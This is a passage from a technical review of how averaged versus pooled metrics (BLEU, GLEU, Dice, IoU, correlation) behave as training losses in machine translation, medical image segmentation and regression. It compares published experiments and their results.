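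PRO samples pairs of candidates for each sentence, keeps up to 50 pairs with the largest differences in add-one BLEU, and trains a classifier to prefer the better candidate. Nakov and colleagues compared this method with a version that adds each candidate's counts to those of many other sentences before computing BLEU, so the reward approximates a corpus score. They tuned Arabic-to-English systems on three sets of sentences and averaged three runs. The length ratio is the total length of the output divided by that of the references. BLEU is on a scale from 0 to 100.

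| Tuning set | Reward | Length ratio | Corpus BLEU | Average sentence BLEU |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| NIST, four references | Sentence | 0.981 | 45.65 | 46.20 |
| | Corpus | 1.000 | 45.83 | 45.83 |
| IWSLT, one reference | Sentence | 0.958 | 26.96 | 32.03 |
| | Corpus | 1.000 | 27.06 | 31.50 |
| IWSLT, tuning and test sets swapped | Sentence | 0.952 | 26.08 | 31.35 |
| | Corpus | 1.000 | 26.15 | 30.73 |

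On all three sets, training with each reward gave a higher value of that reward's own score than training with the other. This result is stronger evidence of a conflict than the 77 of 195 opposite steps that Yuan and colleagues counted in translation, because it compares finished runs that differ only in the reward.

The damage to corpus BLEU was small, though. In the last pair of rows, the output was 4.8% too short, giving a brevity penalty of about 0.95, yet corpus BLEU was only 0.07 points lower. This may be because, as in the example with five extra words, leaving out words that would have been wrong barely lowers corpus BLEU while the total output is too short. On the test sets, switching to the corpus reward changed BLEU by +0.14, −0.14 and +0.29 points.

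To check whether PRO itself caused the short translations, Nakov and colleagues used the sentence-level reward in MIRA, a different tuning program that normally uses something close to corpus BLEU. MIRA's length ratios fell from 0.998–1.006 to 0.974–0.986, so the reward causes short output in both programs. PRO's translations were even shorter, so its method of choosing pairs probably contributes too.

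Nakov and colleagues also blame add-one smoothing, because it raises the precisions but leaves the brevity penalty unchanged. Using unsmoothed sentence BLEU closed no more than a third of the length gap, so smoothing seems to be the smaller cause. Adding one word to each reference length in the penalty worked much better, bringing the length ratios to about 0.99 and raising test BLEU by up to 0.65 points. Nakov and colleagues regard this as restoring the balance between precision and brevity, but it would lengthen the output whatever had made it short, because it raises the target length of every sentence by one word.

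Both explanations predict more trouble with short sentences, where one word is a larger share of the total. *Robust Tuning Datasets for Statistical Machine Translation* (Nakov and Vogel, 2017) tuned PRO on subsets of a data set with one reference per sentence. With the shortest half of the sentences, the output was about 10% too short and test BLEU was 27.44. With the longest half, the output was about 3% too short and BLEU was 29.51, better than the 28.88 from the full set. A random half scored 28.96, so the improvement came from sentence length rather than from using fewer sentences.

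### Google's replacement for sentence BLEU

In 2016, Google's translation engineers avoided the zeros by using a different reward, which they named GLEU. (Researchers in grammar correction use the same name for another metric.) GLEU puts phrases of one to four words into a single count. It computes the share of the output's phrases that match the reference and the share of the reference's phrases that match the output, and takes the lower value. This is the same as

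$$\text{GLEU}=\frac{\text{matching phrases}}{\max(\text{phrases in the output},\ \text{phrases in the reference})}.$$

Sentence A from the earlier table has 13 matches among 34 phrases, so its GLEU is 0.38 even though its BLEU is zero. GLEU removes such zeros without smoothing, and it penalises output that is too short or too long. But training still averages the GLEU of individual sentences with equal weights, so a long output cannot make up for a short one elsewhere, and the bias from averaging remains.

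The engineers first trained a neural network to give the reference translations high probability, then refined it with reinforcement learning. For each sentence, the program sampled 15 translations, scored them with GLEU, and shifted probability toward those that scored above average. The engineers kept a small share of the original objective to stabilise training. Averaged over eight models, refinement raised corpus BLEU from 38.95 to 39.92 for English to French, but lowered it from 24.67 to 24.60 for English to German.

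Part of the French gain seems to come from output that covered the source sentence more fully. A translation program searches for a likely translation, and without a correction this search favours short ones. On development data, refinement added 1.7 BLEU points without corrections for length and coverage, but only 0.8 points when the engineers tuned those corrections for both models. Tuning the corrections could therefore provide about half of the benefit without any change to training.

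Human raters, who scored translations of 500 sentences from 0 to 6, did not notice an improvement. Combining eight refined models instead of eight unrefined ones raised BLEU from 40.35 to 41.16, while the average rating went from 4.46 to 4.44. Human translations received 4.82, so there was room to improve. The engineers suggested that the sample might be too small, that the BLEU gain might be too small for people to notice, or that BLEU might not match what people value. Because of these doubts, they left the refinement out of their experiments with Google's production data.

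### Scoring a batch as a document

Saunders, Stahlberg and Byrne (2020), in *Using Context in Neural Machine Translation Training Objectives*, treated each mini-batch as a document and computed one BLEU score for all its sentences together. They could do this without smoothing because a document almost always contains some four-word phrases that match the reference translation.

Their method is a form of minimum risk training. The model samples translations, each sample has a cost (here, 1 minus BLEU), and training lowers the expected cost by making expensive samples less likely. As in reinforcement learning, the program needs only the value of BLEU and not its slope. If $Y_1,\dots,Y_N$ are sampled translations of a whole document $X$, with costs $D(Y_n)$, the gradient is approximately

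$$\frac1N\sum_{n=1}^{N} D(Y_n)\,\nabla\log P(Y_n\mid X).$$

The model translates each sentence separately, so the log-probability of a document's translation is the sum of the log-probabilities of its sentences. Each sampled sentence is then assigned the loss of the document that contains it.

With eight samples for each of 20 sentences, there are $8^{20}$ possible documents, or about a billion billion. Saunders and colleagues used only eight of them. They sorted each sentence's samples by sentence BLEU, then built the first document from the best sample of every sentence, the second from the second-best, and so on.

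The sorting matters because random grouping can hide the differences between samples. Suppose the samples for one sentence score 0.6, 0.4 and 0.2, those for another score 0.5, 0.3 and 0.1, and a document's score is roughly the average of its sentences' scores. Sorted documents score 0.55, 0.35 and 0.15. A random grouping might pair 0.6 with 0.1, 0.4 with 0.3 and 0.2 with 0.5. All three documents would then score 0.35, so the model would get no training signal to separate good samples from bad.

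The team started with an English-to-German model that scored 42.7 BLEU on a news test set, then fine-tuned it on older news. They drew the batches either at random or from one real document at a time.

| Test BLEU (42.7 before fine-tuning) | Random batches, 4 samples | Random batches, 8 samples | Single-document batches, 4 samples | Single-document batches, 8 samples |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sentence reward | 42.6 | 43.5 | 42.6 | 43.5 |
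| Document reward, random grouping | 41.7 | 43.1 | 43.1 | 43.0 |
| Document reward, sorted grouping | 43.4 | 43.7 | 43.4 | 43.9 |

With sorted documents, the document reward beats the sentence reward in every column, by 0.2 or 0.4 points with eight samples and by 0.8 points with four. Sampling takes most of the computing time in this kind of training, so good results from four samples are useful.

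It is less clear that the improvement comes from matching the test metric. Random grouping also uses document BLEU, and does so more faithfully, because independently drawn samples form a fair draw from the model's possible documents. Yet with eight samples it does worse than the sentence reward. Sorting makes each sample's cost depend mainly on its rank among the translations of the same sentence, which may be a less noisy signal. Saunders and colleagues attribute the advantage with few samples to document scores evening out variation between individual samples. A useful control would keep the sorted groups but give every sample the average sentence BLEU of its group. If that did equally well, the gain would come from the grouping rather than from pooling the counts.

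The team's results with TER (translation edit rate) support the same conclusion. TER divides the number of edits needed to correct a translation by the length of the reference, so lower is better. As with recall, weighting sentences by reference length would make the average equal the pooled score. In single-document batches, the document reward had a larger lead with TER, scoring 38.9 against 40.5 for the sentence reward, which did worse than no fine-tuning (39.2). Wrong weights may have hurt the sentence reward, but Saunders and colleagues suggest that TER is too noisy for single sentences.

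*Addressing Exposure Bias With Document Minimum Risk Training* (Saunders and Byrne, 2020) applied the document reward to four translation directions in a later competition on biomedical texts. Changes in test BLEU ranged from −0.2 to +1.0 points. The paper did not compare the document reward with a sentence reward, so its results provide little evidence about the value of pooling.

People may not notice gains of this size. *Results of WMT23 Metrics Shared Task* (Freitag, Mathur and colleagues, 2023) estimates how far apart two systems' BLEU scores must be for there to be an 80% chance that professional translators would find a significant difference. The estimates were 2.2 points for Chinese to English, 3.5 for Hebrew to English and 11 for English to German, though the last was unstable. They come from systems that differ in many ways, so they are only a rough guide to comparing two versions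 of one model, but the gaps between sentence and corpus rewards in all of these experiments are well below these thresholds.

### Do averaged scores agree better with people?

So far, this section has treated corpus BLEU as the target and the averaged score as a poor substitute. Cavalin, Domingues and Pinhanez (2025), in *Sentence-level Aggregation of Lexical Metrics Correlates Stronger with Human Judgements*, take the opposite view and urge researchers to stop pooling, which they argue gives long sentences too much weight. Like Yuan and colleagues, they say the two scores differ because one is an average of ratios and the other a ratio of averages.

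The data come from the 2023 metrics competition at WMT, the Conference on Machine Translation. Correlations, on a scale from −1 to 1, show how closely each version of BLEU tracked human ratings of the translation systems. For ratings based on errors that experts had marked, the correlation was 0.425 for corpus BLEU and 0.776 for averaged sentence BLEU. For direct quality ratings on a scale from 0 to 100, the correlations were −0.006 and 0.729, respectively. If these figures were right, corpus BLEU would be no help in predicting the direct ratings.

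Another result in the paper makes the corpus figures hard to believe. Cavalin and colleagues drew 1,000 random resamples of 1,000 sentences from each test set, computed corpus BLEU on each, and averaged the scores. This bootstrap mean should be nearly identical to the original corpus BLEU, since even the 25-sentence blocks in the 2002 experiment came close to the full score. But the reported correlation between the two is only 0.53, and over all systems corpus BLEU averages 0.29 while the bootstrap mean averages 0.43.

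Cavalin and colleagues also found that corpus scores from 100 sentences agreed with the bootstrap mean hardly better than scores from a single sentence. They conclude that corpus BLEU is statistically weak, but an error in the calculation seems more likely. If the program scored only one sentence from each list it received, the corpus score would depend on that sentence alone, and adding more would not help. The bootstrap mean would then be an average of 1,000 single-sentence scores, which would explain its 0.95 correlation with the averaged score. This explanation is a guess, and there seems to be no published reply or correction.

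The official results provide a more direct check. Freitag and colleagues computed corpus BLEU with the same software for the same competition. BLEU's correlations with the expert error ratings were 0.917 for English to German, 0.769 for Hebrew to English and 0.734 for Chinese to English, averaging 0.807. They also tested chrF, a similar metric that matches character sequences, and averaged it over sentences.

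| Average correlation with expert error ratings | Cavalin and colleagues | Freitag and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Corpus BLEU | 0.425 | 0.807 |
| Averaged sentence BLEU | 0.776 | |
| Averaged sentence chrF | 0.806 | 0.817 |

The two analyses nearly agree on the averaged metric but differ widely on the pooled one, so the 2025 paper's corpus scores are probably wrong. With the official figure, corpus BLEU does at least as well as the averaged version. The near-zero correlation with direct ratings also conflicts with the official results. Across eight translation directions, BLEU put 77% of 793 pairs of systems in the same order as the human raters, compared with 58% for a metric that assigned scores at random.

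Averaging sentence scores may still have a small advantage. On data from 2012 and 2013, Chen and Cherry found that sentence BLEU weighted by reference length correlated slightly better with human judgements than corpus BLEU did. The correlations were 0.754 to 0.766 against 0.720 for translation into English, and 0.715 to 0.734 against 0.712 for translation out of English, but the agreement in rank order was almost unchanged. In the 2023 competition, a version of BLEU that splits words into smaller pieces and averages over sentences had a mean correlation of 0.832, against 0.807 for ordinary BLEU, but either the splitting or the averaging could explain the difference.

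The human ratings are also averages, and how they weight segments affects the comparison. The expert score for a segment of text is the sum of penalties for its errors, 5 for most major errors and 1 for most minor ones. Long segments have room for more errors, so they influence a system's total more, as they do in corpus BLEU. Direct ratings run from 0 to 100 regardless of segment length, so averaging them comes closer to weighting segments equally. Corpus BLEU should therefore agree relatively better with expert error counts, and averaged BLEU with direct ratings. Testing this would require correctly computing both versions of BLEU on the same systems.

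### How far researchers still use BLEU

In the 2023 competition, BLEU came 28th of 32 metrics, far behind neural networks trained on human ratings. Freitag and colleagues observed that researchers were still reluctant to give it up, partly because they had a feel for what a difference in BLEU meant. Cavalin and colleagues examined 345 papers from two leading conferences between 2020 and 2023 that reported translation results. BLEU appeared in 341 of them and COMET, a widely used learned metric, in 36. At least 122 of the papers did not make clear how BLEU was computed, though most of the others probably used the pooled version, the default in standard software.

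That count ends before 2025, so it does not show how far BLEU has declined since. Cavalin and colleagues argued for BLEU in 2025 because learned metrics work for only about a hundred of the world's roughly 7,000 languages. The same limit applies to training. Developers can use a learned metric as the reward for major languages, but for most others, counting matches with a reference translation is still one of the few automatic options.

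## Dice in image segmentation

A segmentation program labels each pixel of an image (or voxel of a three-dimensional scan) as belonging or not belonging to a target, such as an organ or a tumour. Dice measures how well the region the program marks overlaps the region an expert marked. Medical benchmarks usually average the Dice scores of single images, whereas BLEU pools its counts. A loss therefore matches the benchmark when it averages over images rather than pooling them.

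### Soft Dice

Milletari, Navab and Ahmadi (2016), in *V-Net*, wanted a loss for scans in which the target fills only a small region. Networks trained on such scans with ordinary losses tended to label almost everything as background. Their soft Dice replaces yes-or-no decisions with the network's probabilities $p_j$. With $y_j=1$ for target voxels and 0 for the rest, it is

$$D=\frac{2\sum_j p_jy_j}{\sum_j p_j^2+\sum_j y_j^2},$$

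and training minimises $1-D$. On 30 prostate scans, their network had a mean Dice of 0.869 with this loss and 0.739 with a form of cross-entropy that gave extra weight to the rarer class.

Many later programs leave out the squares. Kervadec and de Bruijne (2023), in *On the dice loss gradient and the ways to mimic it*, showed that the slope of this simpler loss takes only two values in each image, one for target pixels and one for background. If $U$ is the sum of all the labels and probabilities in the image, their result can be written as

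$$\frac{\partial(1-D)}{\partial p_j}=\frac{D-2y_j}{U}.$$

If a pixel belongs to the target with probability $q$, the slope of the soft Dice loss $1-D$ with respect to that pixel's predicted probability is about $(D-2q)/U$ on average, where $D$ is the current Dice and $U$ is the sum of the predicted and true target sizes. Training therefore raises the predicted probability when $q$ is more than $D/2$, the same threshold as for F1. Dividing by $U$ makes the slopes steeper in images with small targets, so each pixel there has more influence on training.

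### Image, batch and data set

A program can compute Dice for each image and average the scores, or compute it on the pooled pixels of a mini-batch or of the whole data set. Suppose one image shows a large organ and another a small lesion, and in each image two models both flag as many pixels as the target contains.

| | Organ: 10,000 pixels | Lesion: 100 pixels | Mean Dice | Pooled Dice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
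| Model 1 | 9,500 shared (0.95) | 10 shared (0.10) | 0.525 | 0.942 |
| Model 2 | 9,300 shared (0.93) | 60 shared (0.60) | 0.765 | 0.927 |

Model 1 missed almost all of the lesion, but this barely lowers its pooled score. Finding one more lesion pixel raises the mean a hundred times as much as finding one more organ pixel, but both raise the pooled score equally. If the benchmark reports the mean, a loss that pools the two images would favour the model with the lower mean.

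Benchmarks normally score each class separately, so in practice the gap comes from targets of different sizes within one class. The prostate competition that Milletari and colleagues entered calculates Dice for each scan and reports the average. BraTS, a brain tumour competition, also scores each patient separately, although its 2020 edition ranked entrants on each case and then averaged the ranks.

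Benchmarks of everyday photographs usually pool pixel counts across images before computing a score. They use intersection over union (IoU), which divides the shared pixels by the pixels in either outline and equals $D/(2-D)$, where $D$ is the Dice score. *Revisiting Evaluation Metrics for Semantic Segmentation* (Wang, Berman and colleagues, 2023) reports that the PASCAL VOC competition has pooled each class over the whole data set since 2008, and that many later benchmarks copied it, including Cityscapes (street scenes) and ADE20K (varied scenes).

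Wang and colleagues trained 15 networks on a dozen data sets and found that pooled IoU was typically higher than the per-image average. The covariance formula predicts this if networks outline large objects better than small ones. The networks ranked similarly on both scores, but some comparisons depended heavily on which score was used. For trucks in Cityscapes, DeepLabV3 had a pooled IoU of 81.5, compared with 65.6 for U-Net, which segments trucks close to the camera poorly. The per-image averages were 53.9 for DeepLabV3 and 53.0 for U-Net.

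### Training for each score

Wang and colleagues also ran an experiment in which they kept the network and the smooth version of IoU the same and changed only whether the loss pooled the images or averaged over them. The 2021 text study lacked this kind of experiment.

| Test IoU | Cityscapes, pooled | Cityscapes, per image | ADE20K, pooled | ADE20K, per image |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cross-entropy | 80.67 | 67.61 | 45.01 | 39.66 |
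| Pooled IoU loss | 81.22 | 68.97 | 47.21 | 46.69 |
| Per-image IoU loss | 80.75 | 70.49 | 46.55 | 46.97 |

The loss that matches the score does best in every column, but only the 1.5-point difference in the second column is well beyond the variation between runs. On ADE20K, replacing cross-entropy with either IoU loss mattered far more than which IoU loss was used.

The table's per-image scores average each class over images before averaging over classes. A model trained with a loss that instead averaged over the classes within each image reached a pooled IoU of 80.29 on Cityscapes, slightly below cross-entropy. Wang and colleagues point out that engineers may train with a similar loss by accident. Popular software computes the loss separately on each GPU, which may hold only a few images, so a loss intended to pool a large batch behaves more like a per-image one.

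### Images with no target

If an image contains no target, a single false pixel gives a Dice of zero, and an empty outline gives 0/0. For such images, BraTS scores an empty outline as 1 and anything else as 0. In *nnU-Net for Brain Tumor Segmentation*, Isensee, Jäger and colleagues (2020) took advantage of this rule by deleting one type of tumour tissue from their program's output whenever its predicted volume was below a threshold. This erased some real tumour, but the average Dice could still rise because of the perfect scores on patients without that tissue.

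With a smoothing constant $c$, an image with no target and $m$ false pixels scores $c/(m+c)$. If $c=10{,}000$, one false pixel lowers the score by only 0.01%. But a constant that large hides failures on small targets. Model 1's lesion outline would score $(20+10{,}000)/(200+10{,}000)=0.98$.

The constant also determines whether the network learns anything from empty images. If the probabilities in such an image add up to $v$, the slope for each pixel is

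$$\frac{c}{(v+c)^2},$$

which is close to zero when $c$ is much smaller than $v$. Many programs use a tiny constant, such as $10^{-7}$, merely to avoid dividing by zero. Tilborghs, Bertels and colleagues (2022), in *The Dice loss in the context of missing or empty labels*, recommend setting $c$ to the average target size, which could be thousands of voxels. They chose it to match the slope that a very large pooled batch would give. It is also the value that makes the slope steepest when $v$ equals that average size.

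One experiment on brain scans erased the expert outlines of all 75 lower-grade tumours from the training data and kept those of the 210 high-grade ones. With a per-image loss and a tiny constant, the network ignored the empty outlines and still found the lower-grade tumours in new patients, with a Dice of about 0.88. When the loss pooled batches of two to eight scans, the network learned to leave many of these tumours unmarked, and Dice fell to between 0.20 and 0.24. The recommended constant had a similar effect without pooling. Ignoring empty outlines is useful if the expert skipped those scans, but harmful if the scans contain no tumour.

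A tiny constant can also destabilise training. Lightrun's *Training instability with Dice Loss/Tversky Loss* reproduces a 2020 discussion among users and developers of MONAI, an open-source toolkit for medical imaging. One user was training a network on two-dimensional slices of fetal scans when the loss suddenly jumped and the gradients dropped to zero. Removing the constant from the numerator, but not the denominator, fixed the problem. A likely explanation is that an empty slice scores close to 1 only if its predicted probabilities add up to less than the constant. With a constant of $10^{-5}$, this requires extremely confident outputs across the whole slice. Outputs that extreme also make the gradients vanish for slices that contain a target. Without the constant in the numerator, an empty slice scores zero whatever the network predicts, so it does not affect training with a per-image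 loss.

### MONAI and nnU-Net

By default, MONAI computed the Dice loss for each image and averaged over the batch. The same user noticed that nnU-Net, a program that automatically configures a segmentation network for each data set, instead pooled the batch and computed a single loss. The user tried both losses in both programs, and the pooled loss clearly did better in each. nnU-Net also did much better than MONAI overall, but mostly because its networks trained on patches about five times as large. MONAI's smaller patches were probably empty more often, which favoured pooling.

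Isensee and colleagues obtained a different result on BraTS with batches of five. They trained three pairs of models that differed only in whether the loss was computed per image or over the batch. Switching to the batch loss changed the mean Dice by −0.28, +0.05 and −0.04 points in cross-validation on 369 patients, and by −0.61, −0.09 and −0.29 points on 125 other patients. The mostly lower scores are consistent with a benchmark that averages over patients, but the differences are small. One patient without the relevant tumour tissue can move the 125-patient averages by 0.27 points, because a single false-positive voxel changes the Dice for that tissue from 1 to 0. Under the competition's ranking method, each loss won three of the six comparisons.

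The two results may differ because the training images covered different amounts of a scan. The MONAI user trained on slices, but benchmarks score the entire three-dimensional scan. A per-slice loss gives a slice through the tip of an organ as much weight as one through its middle, whereas the benchmark gives it less. Pooling all the slices of one patient would match the benchmark exactly. Pooling a random batch mixes patients, but it still reduces the weight of slices with very little target. In BraTS, each training patch was a cube 128 voxels wide, large enough to contain much of the brain, so there was less to gain from pooling.

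The original version of *nnU-Net* (2018) used a rule that fits this explanation. It averaged the Dice loss over samples when each sample was nearly a whole patient, and otherwise computed it over the pooled batch. *Splenomegaly Segmentation on Multi-modal MRI using Deep Convolutional Networks* (2018) pooled batches of 12 slices because some slices did not contain the spleen.

*Extending nn-UNet for brain tumor segmentation* (Isensee et al., 2021) gives another reason to pool Dice over the batch. When the loss is computed per image, small errors on small targets produce large gradients, which are harmful if the expert's outline is wrong. The paper adopted the batch version for this reason.

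Kodym, Španěl and Herout (2018), in *Segmentation of Head and Neck Organs at Risk Using CNN*, proposed a batch Dice loss for training on slices. With the per-image loss, their network sometimes missed the optic nerves altogether, and the batch loss appeared to solve this. But the improvement can't come from the formulas as printed. Both sum over all labels, apparently including background, and the probabilities at each pixel add up to 1, so the denominators are constant and both losses equal one minus the average probability of the correct label. The experiments presumably used a different version, perhaps one that left out the background.

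### Six medical tasks

Eelbode, Bertels and colleagues (2020), in *Optimization for Medical Image Segmentation*, counted 96 papers at a large 2018 conference that trained segmentation models and judged them by Dice or IoU. Only 28 reported using a loss designed for either metric. To test whether the choice of loss mattered, the team trained networks with cross-entropy on six tasks, then continued training with various losses. The table gives the mean Dice per image from five-fold cross-validation.

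| Task | Cross-entropy | Weighted cross-entropy | Soft Dice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Brain tumours | 0.848 | 0.808 | 0.870 |
| Final stroke damage | 0.281 | 0.310 | 0.362 |
| Acute stroke damage | 0.463 | 0.487 | 0.538 |
| Wisdom teeth | 0.942 | 0.903 | 0.944 |
| Bowel polyps | 0.635 | 0.602 | 0.656 |
| White-matter lesions | 0.672 | 0.492 | 0.712 |

Soft Dice beat cross-entropy on every task, and significantly so on all but tooth segmentation. Two losses based on IoU did about as well as soft Dice. The gains were largest on the two stroke tasks, where Dice scores were lowest, and smallest on tooth segmentation, where they were highest, roughly as the F1 threshold predicts.

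The weighted cross-entropy gave target and background equal total weight. With these weights and a cutoff of one half, a network flags every pixel whose true probability of being target exceeds the target's share of the image. For the white-matter lesions, that share was about 0.5%. The best threshold for Dice is half the best attainable Dice score, which probably puts it around 35% for this task. This gap explains why the weighted loss did so badly there.

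The target's rarity alone does not explain the advantage of soft Dice. The team masked the polyp images so that the target filled between 5% and 50% of the counted area, and soft Dice still led at 50%, by 0.765 to 0.757. A weakness of the study is that it used a cutoff of 0.5 for every loss. Cross-entropy produced outlines that were systematically too small, so a lower cutoff might have recovered part of the difference.

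Kervadec and de Bruijne found no clear advantage for soft Dice on heart and prostate scans. Cross-entropy did better in three of four comparisons, but the test sets had only 20 and 10 patients. Mean Dice was between 0.80 and 0.88, high enough that similar segmentations are optimal for both losses.

The text experiments of Yuan and colleagues favoured cross-entropy, but their Dice loss scored each decision separately, which reduces Dice to accuracy. In the 2020 study, a brain scan supplied about 1.5 million decisions to one ratio, so the loss measured Dice itself and, like the test score, averaged it over images. The text study also squared the terms in the denominator. Eelbode and colleagues tested the loss with and without the squares and got slightly higher scores without them on all six tasks, by up to 0.017.

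They also report that Dice and IoU ranked the losses in the same order. The orders must match for pooled scores, because IoU is an increasing function of Dice, but they can differ for scores averaged over images. Two images with Dice scores of 0.50 and 1.00 have a lower mean Dice than two images that both score 0.76, but a higher mean IoU (0.67 against 0.61). The orders differed slightly in the team's own results for final stroke damage, where soft Dice beat one of the IoU losses on mean Dice (0.362 to 0.357) but lost on mean IoU (0.244 to 0.245).

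### Volume bias

Doctors often want the volume of a tumour or stroke lesion more than its outline. *Theoretical analysis and experimental validation of volume bias* (Bertels, Robben and colleagues, 2021) showed that training with soft Dice can distort estimates of that volume. Suppose 1,000 voxels at a lesion's edge each have a 45% chance of belonging to it. A network trained with cross-entropy should predict 0.45 for each, giving the correct expected volume of 450 voxels. Predictions of 0 or 1 give the best soft Dice, so a network trained with it counts either none of the voxels or all 1,000.

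The direction of the volume error depends on how the uncertainty is divided. If the whole edge region is either lesion or not, the prediction switches from 0 to 1 at a probability of one half, and underestimates are as likely as overestimates. If the edge consists of many independent parts, the prediction switches at a lower probability, consistent with the threshold of half the best Dice. More uncertain voxels then fall inside the outline, so the volume tends to be too large.

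In experiments with a mid-sized network, the average volume error for final stroke damage was +13.4 ml after training with soft Dice and −2.9 ml after cross-entropy. For acute damage, the errors were +5.4 and −0.9 ml. A larger network reduced the soft Dice bias for final damage to 2.5 ml. With that network, soft Dice also had a smaller typical error for individual patients than cross-entropy, both for final damage (21.7 against 26.1 ml) and for acute damage (10.7 against 12.4 ml). The bias therefore matters most to someone averaging volumes over many patients, as in a drug trial. Bertels and colleagues suggest checking the volumes separately and recalibrating them if necessary.

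### Choosing between per-image and pooled scores

Wang and colleagues argue for reporting per-image scores alongside pooled ones. Large objects dominate a pooled score, which can hide failures on small objects that matter for safety. Per-image scores also show which images a model handles worst, allow statistical tests, and are easier to compare with human judgements because people usually judge one image at a time. RankSEG's *Metrics*, the documentation of a program that optimises segmentations for Dice or IoU, also recommends per-image scores because large objects dominate pooled ones.

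Pooling treats false alarms more consistently because a false-positive pixel counts the same wherever it appears, and empty images need no special rule. Wang and colleagues leave a class out of an image's score if the class is absent from that image, even if the network has predicted it. If a network predicts a truck on an empty road, its per-image truck score therefore doesn't fall, though its road score may. Pooling also suits tasks in which the total area matters, such as mapping forest from satellite pictures. For medical scans, where each image usually comes from a different patient, the per-image average is the better default.

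A per-image score still pools everything within the image. If a scan contains lesions of 10,000 and 100 voxels, a program that outlines the first perfectly and misses the second has a Dice of 0.995 for the image, but an average of 0.5 over the two lesions. *Training Beyond Convergence* (2026) reports both kinds of score for one model on 35 brain tumour cases. For the whole tumour, mean Dice was 0.923 per patient and 0.880 per lesion, and the lesion score was also lower for the other two tumour regions.

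Much recent work concerns the balance between lesions in one scan. *UnionCE* (2026) and *Component-Adaptive and Lesion-Level Supervision for Improved Small Structure Segmentation in Brain MRI* (2026) both average their metrics over scans, but add separate scores for how many lesions the program finds. *Fine-UNETR for PSMA PET/CT Lesion Segmentation* (2026) compared ordinary soft Dice with a loss that gives half its weight to the Dice of individual lesions. Training took 195 hours of processor time with the lesion loss and 110 with soft Dice. The study averages lesion-level Dice, sensitivity and precision only over real lesions matched to predicted ones, so a lesion the program misses entirely lowers none of these scores.

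The smoothing constant is harder to choose for smaller units, because a constant that is negligible for an organ may be large compared with a lesion of a few voxels. *Exact Dice Degradation Envelopes for Label-Free Segmentation Update Selection* (2026) keeps a positive constant so that two empty outlines score 1. *Learning to Look Closer* (2025) added per-lesion losses to nnU-Net's usual loss. It set the constant to zero after the default made training unstable on one of its datasets of tiny brain lesions.

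## Correlation and ranking metrics computed on small batches

A program can compute F1 or Dice on a single example, even if the result is of little use. A correlation needs at least two examples and a ranking needs several items, so these metrics have no single-example score to average. Training computes them on each mini-batch instead, and the error depends on the batch size and how the examples are sampled.

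### Two correlations

Pearson correlation measures how closely predictions follow the labels along a straight line, on a scale from −1 to 1. Concordance correlation also penalises predictions with the wrong average or the wrong spread. If the labels have mean $\mu_y$ and standard deviation $\sigma_y$, the predictions have mean $\mu_f$ and standard deviation $\sigma_f$, and $C$ is the covariance between the two, then

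$$\rho=\frac{C}{\sigma_y\sigma_f},\qquad \text{CCC}=\frac{2C}{\sigma_y^2+\sigma_f^2+(\mu_y-\mu_f)^2}.$$

For labels 1, 2, 3 and predictions 3, 4, 5, the Pearson correlation is 1 but the concordance correlation is 0.25, because every prediction is too high by 2.

Suppose a model predicts 2, 3, 0, 1 for four examples with labels 1, 2, 3, 4. The Pearson correlation between labels and predictions is −0.6. But if the first two examples form one batch and the last two form another, the correlation within each batch is +1, so the model gets a perfect training score despite reversing the overall trend. Drawing the batches at random only partly corrects this. Of the six possible pairs, two have a correlation of +1 and four have −1, so the average is −0.33 rather than −0.6.

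Any two points lie on a straight line, so the Pearson correlation of a batch of two is always +1 or −1 (unless the two labels or the two predictions are equal). Averaging it over random pairs gives a different measure, Kendall's tau, which is the share of pairs in the right order minus the share in the wrong order. For normally distributed data with a Pearson correlation of 0.9, Kendall's tau is 0.71. A model also can't learn from batches of two when the correlation is used as the loss, because a small change to the predictions leaves it at +1 or −1 and the gradient is therefore zero.

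### A gradient built from running averages

Yan and colleagues start from the gradient for the whole population. Let $z_y$ and $z_f$ be an example's label and prediction, each measured in standard deviations above or below its mean. The gradient of the Pearson correlation is then

$$\nabla\rho=\mathbb E\left[\frac{z_y-\rho\,z_f}{\sigma_f}\,\nabla f\right].$$

The gradient of the correlation is an average over examples, even though the correlation itself is not. The fraction is each example's weight. The first part of the weight raises predictions for examples with above-average labels and lowers the others. The second part pulls predictions back toward their mean, because spreading them out does not improve a correlation. The labels' mean and spread are fixed, so the weight depends on the rest of the data only through $\mu_f$, $\sigma_f$ and $C$. Concordance correlation has a similar formula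 with the same three unknowns.

Ordinary mini-batch training estimates these values from the batch, so they are noisy and depend on the examples whose gradients they weight. In a batch of four, one extreme prediction can account for most of the variance and so reduce the weight on its own gradient. This dependence causes the bias of order $1/B$ described earlier, where $B$ is the batch size.

The remedy is to keep a running estimate of each unknown. At every step, the program computes the batch's predictions, their mean and variance, and their covariance with the labels. It moves each running estimate a fraction $\beta$ of the way toward the new batch value. It then computes the weights from the running estimates, treats them as constants, and updates the model with the weighted gradients. With $\beta=0.05$, as in the main tests, the current batch makes up 5% of each estimate, so an example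 has little influence on its own weight.

Freezing a constant at each step failed for precision because it dropped the part of the gradient that comes from the denominator. It works for correlation because Yan and colleagues differentiate before freezing, which keeps the denominator's contribution as the second part of the weight. The method still needs randomly drawn batches. If each batch came from a single video, its variance would leave out the differences between videos, and the running estimate would have the same error.

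A second version, B2P-U, estimates the variance and covariance from pairs of examples in consecutive batches. This works because the average squared difference between two independent predictions is twice their variance. It also keeps a small store of earlier predictions to stabilize the estimates.

Yan and colleagues prove that the running estimates approach the true values for the current model, and that the expected gradient approaches the true gradient. The proof assumes that $\beta$ shrinks toward zero during training and that the model changes more slowly than the estimates adapt. They acknowledge that it doesn't prove that training itself converges, let alone to a good model. Their experiments keep $\beta$ fixed, and their analysis then allows an error that never vanishes. A small $\beta$ makes the estimates lag behind the model, while a large one makes them follow the noise in each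 batch.

### Measured bias and test scores

To measure the bias, Yan and colleagues generated 4,000 examples with 64 features in two clusters of very unequal size, which makes the variance of a small batch erratic. For each of 60 models along a preset path, they computed the exact gradient on all the data and compared it with gradients from 4,096 random batches.

At a batch size of 4, the average cosine between the batch gradient and the full-data gradient (1 if they point the same way, 0 if they are perpendicular) was 0.16 with the ordinary loss and 0.43 with the corrected loss. The correction also reduced the relative bias, the size of the error in the average gradient divided by the size of the true gradient, from 0.98 to 0.08. With the ordinary loss, the relative bias shrank roughly in proportion to $1/B$ as the batch size $B$ grew from 2 to 32. This implies a relative bias of about 0.12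 at a batch size of 32, still higher than the corrected loss had at 4.

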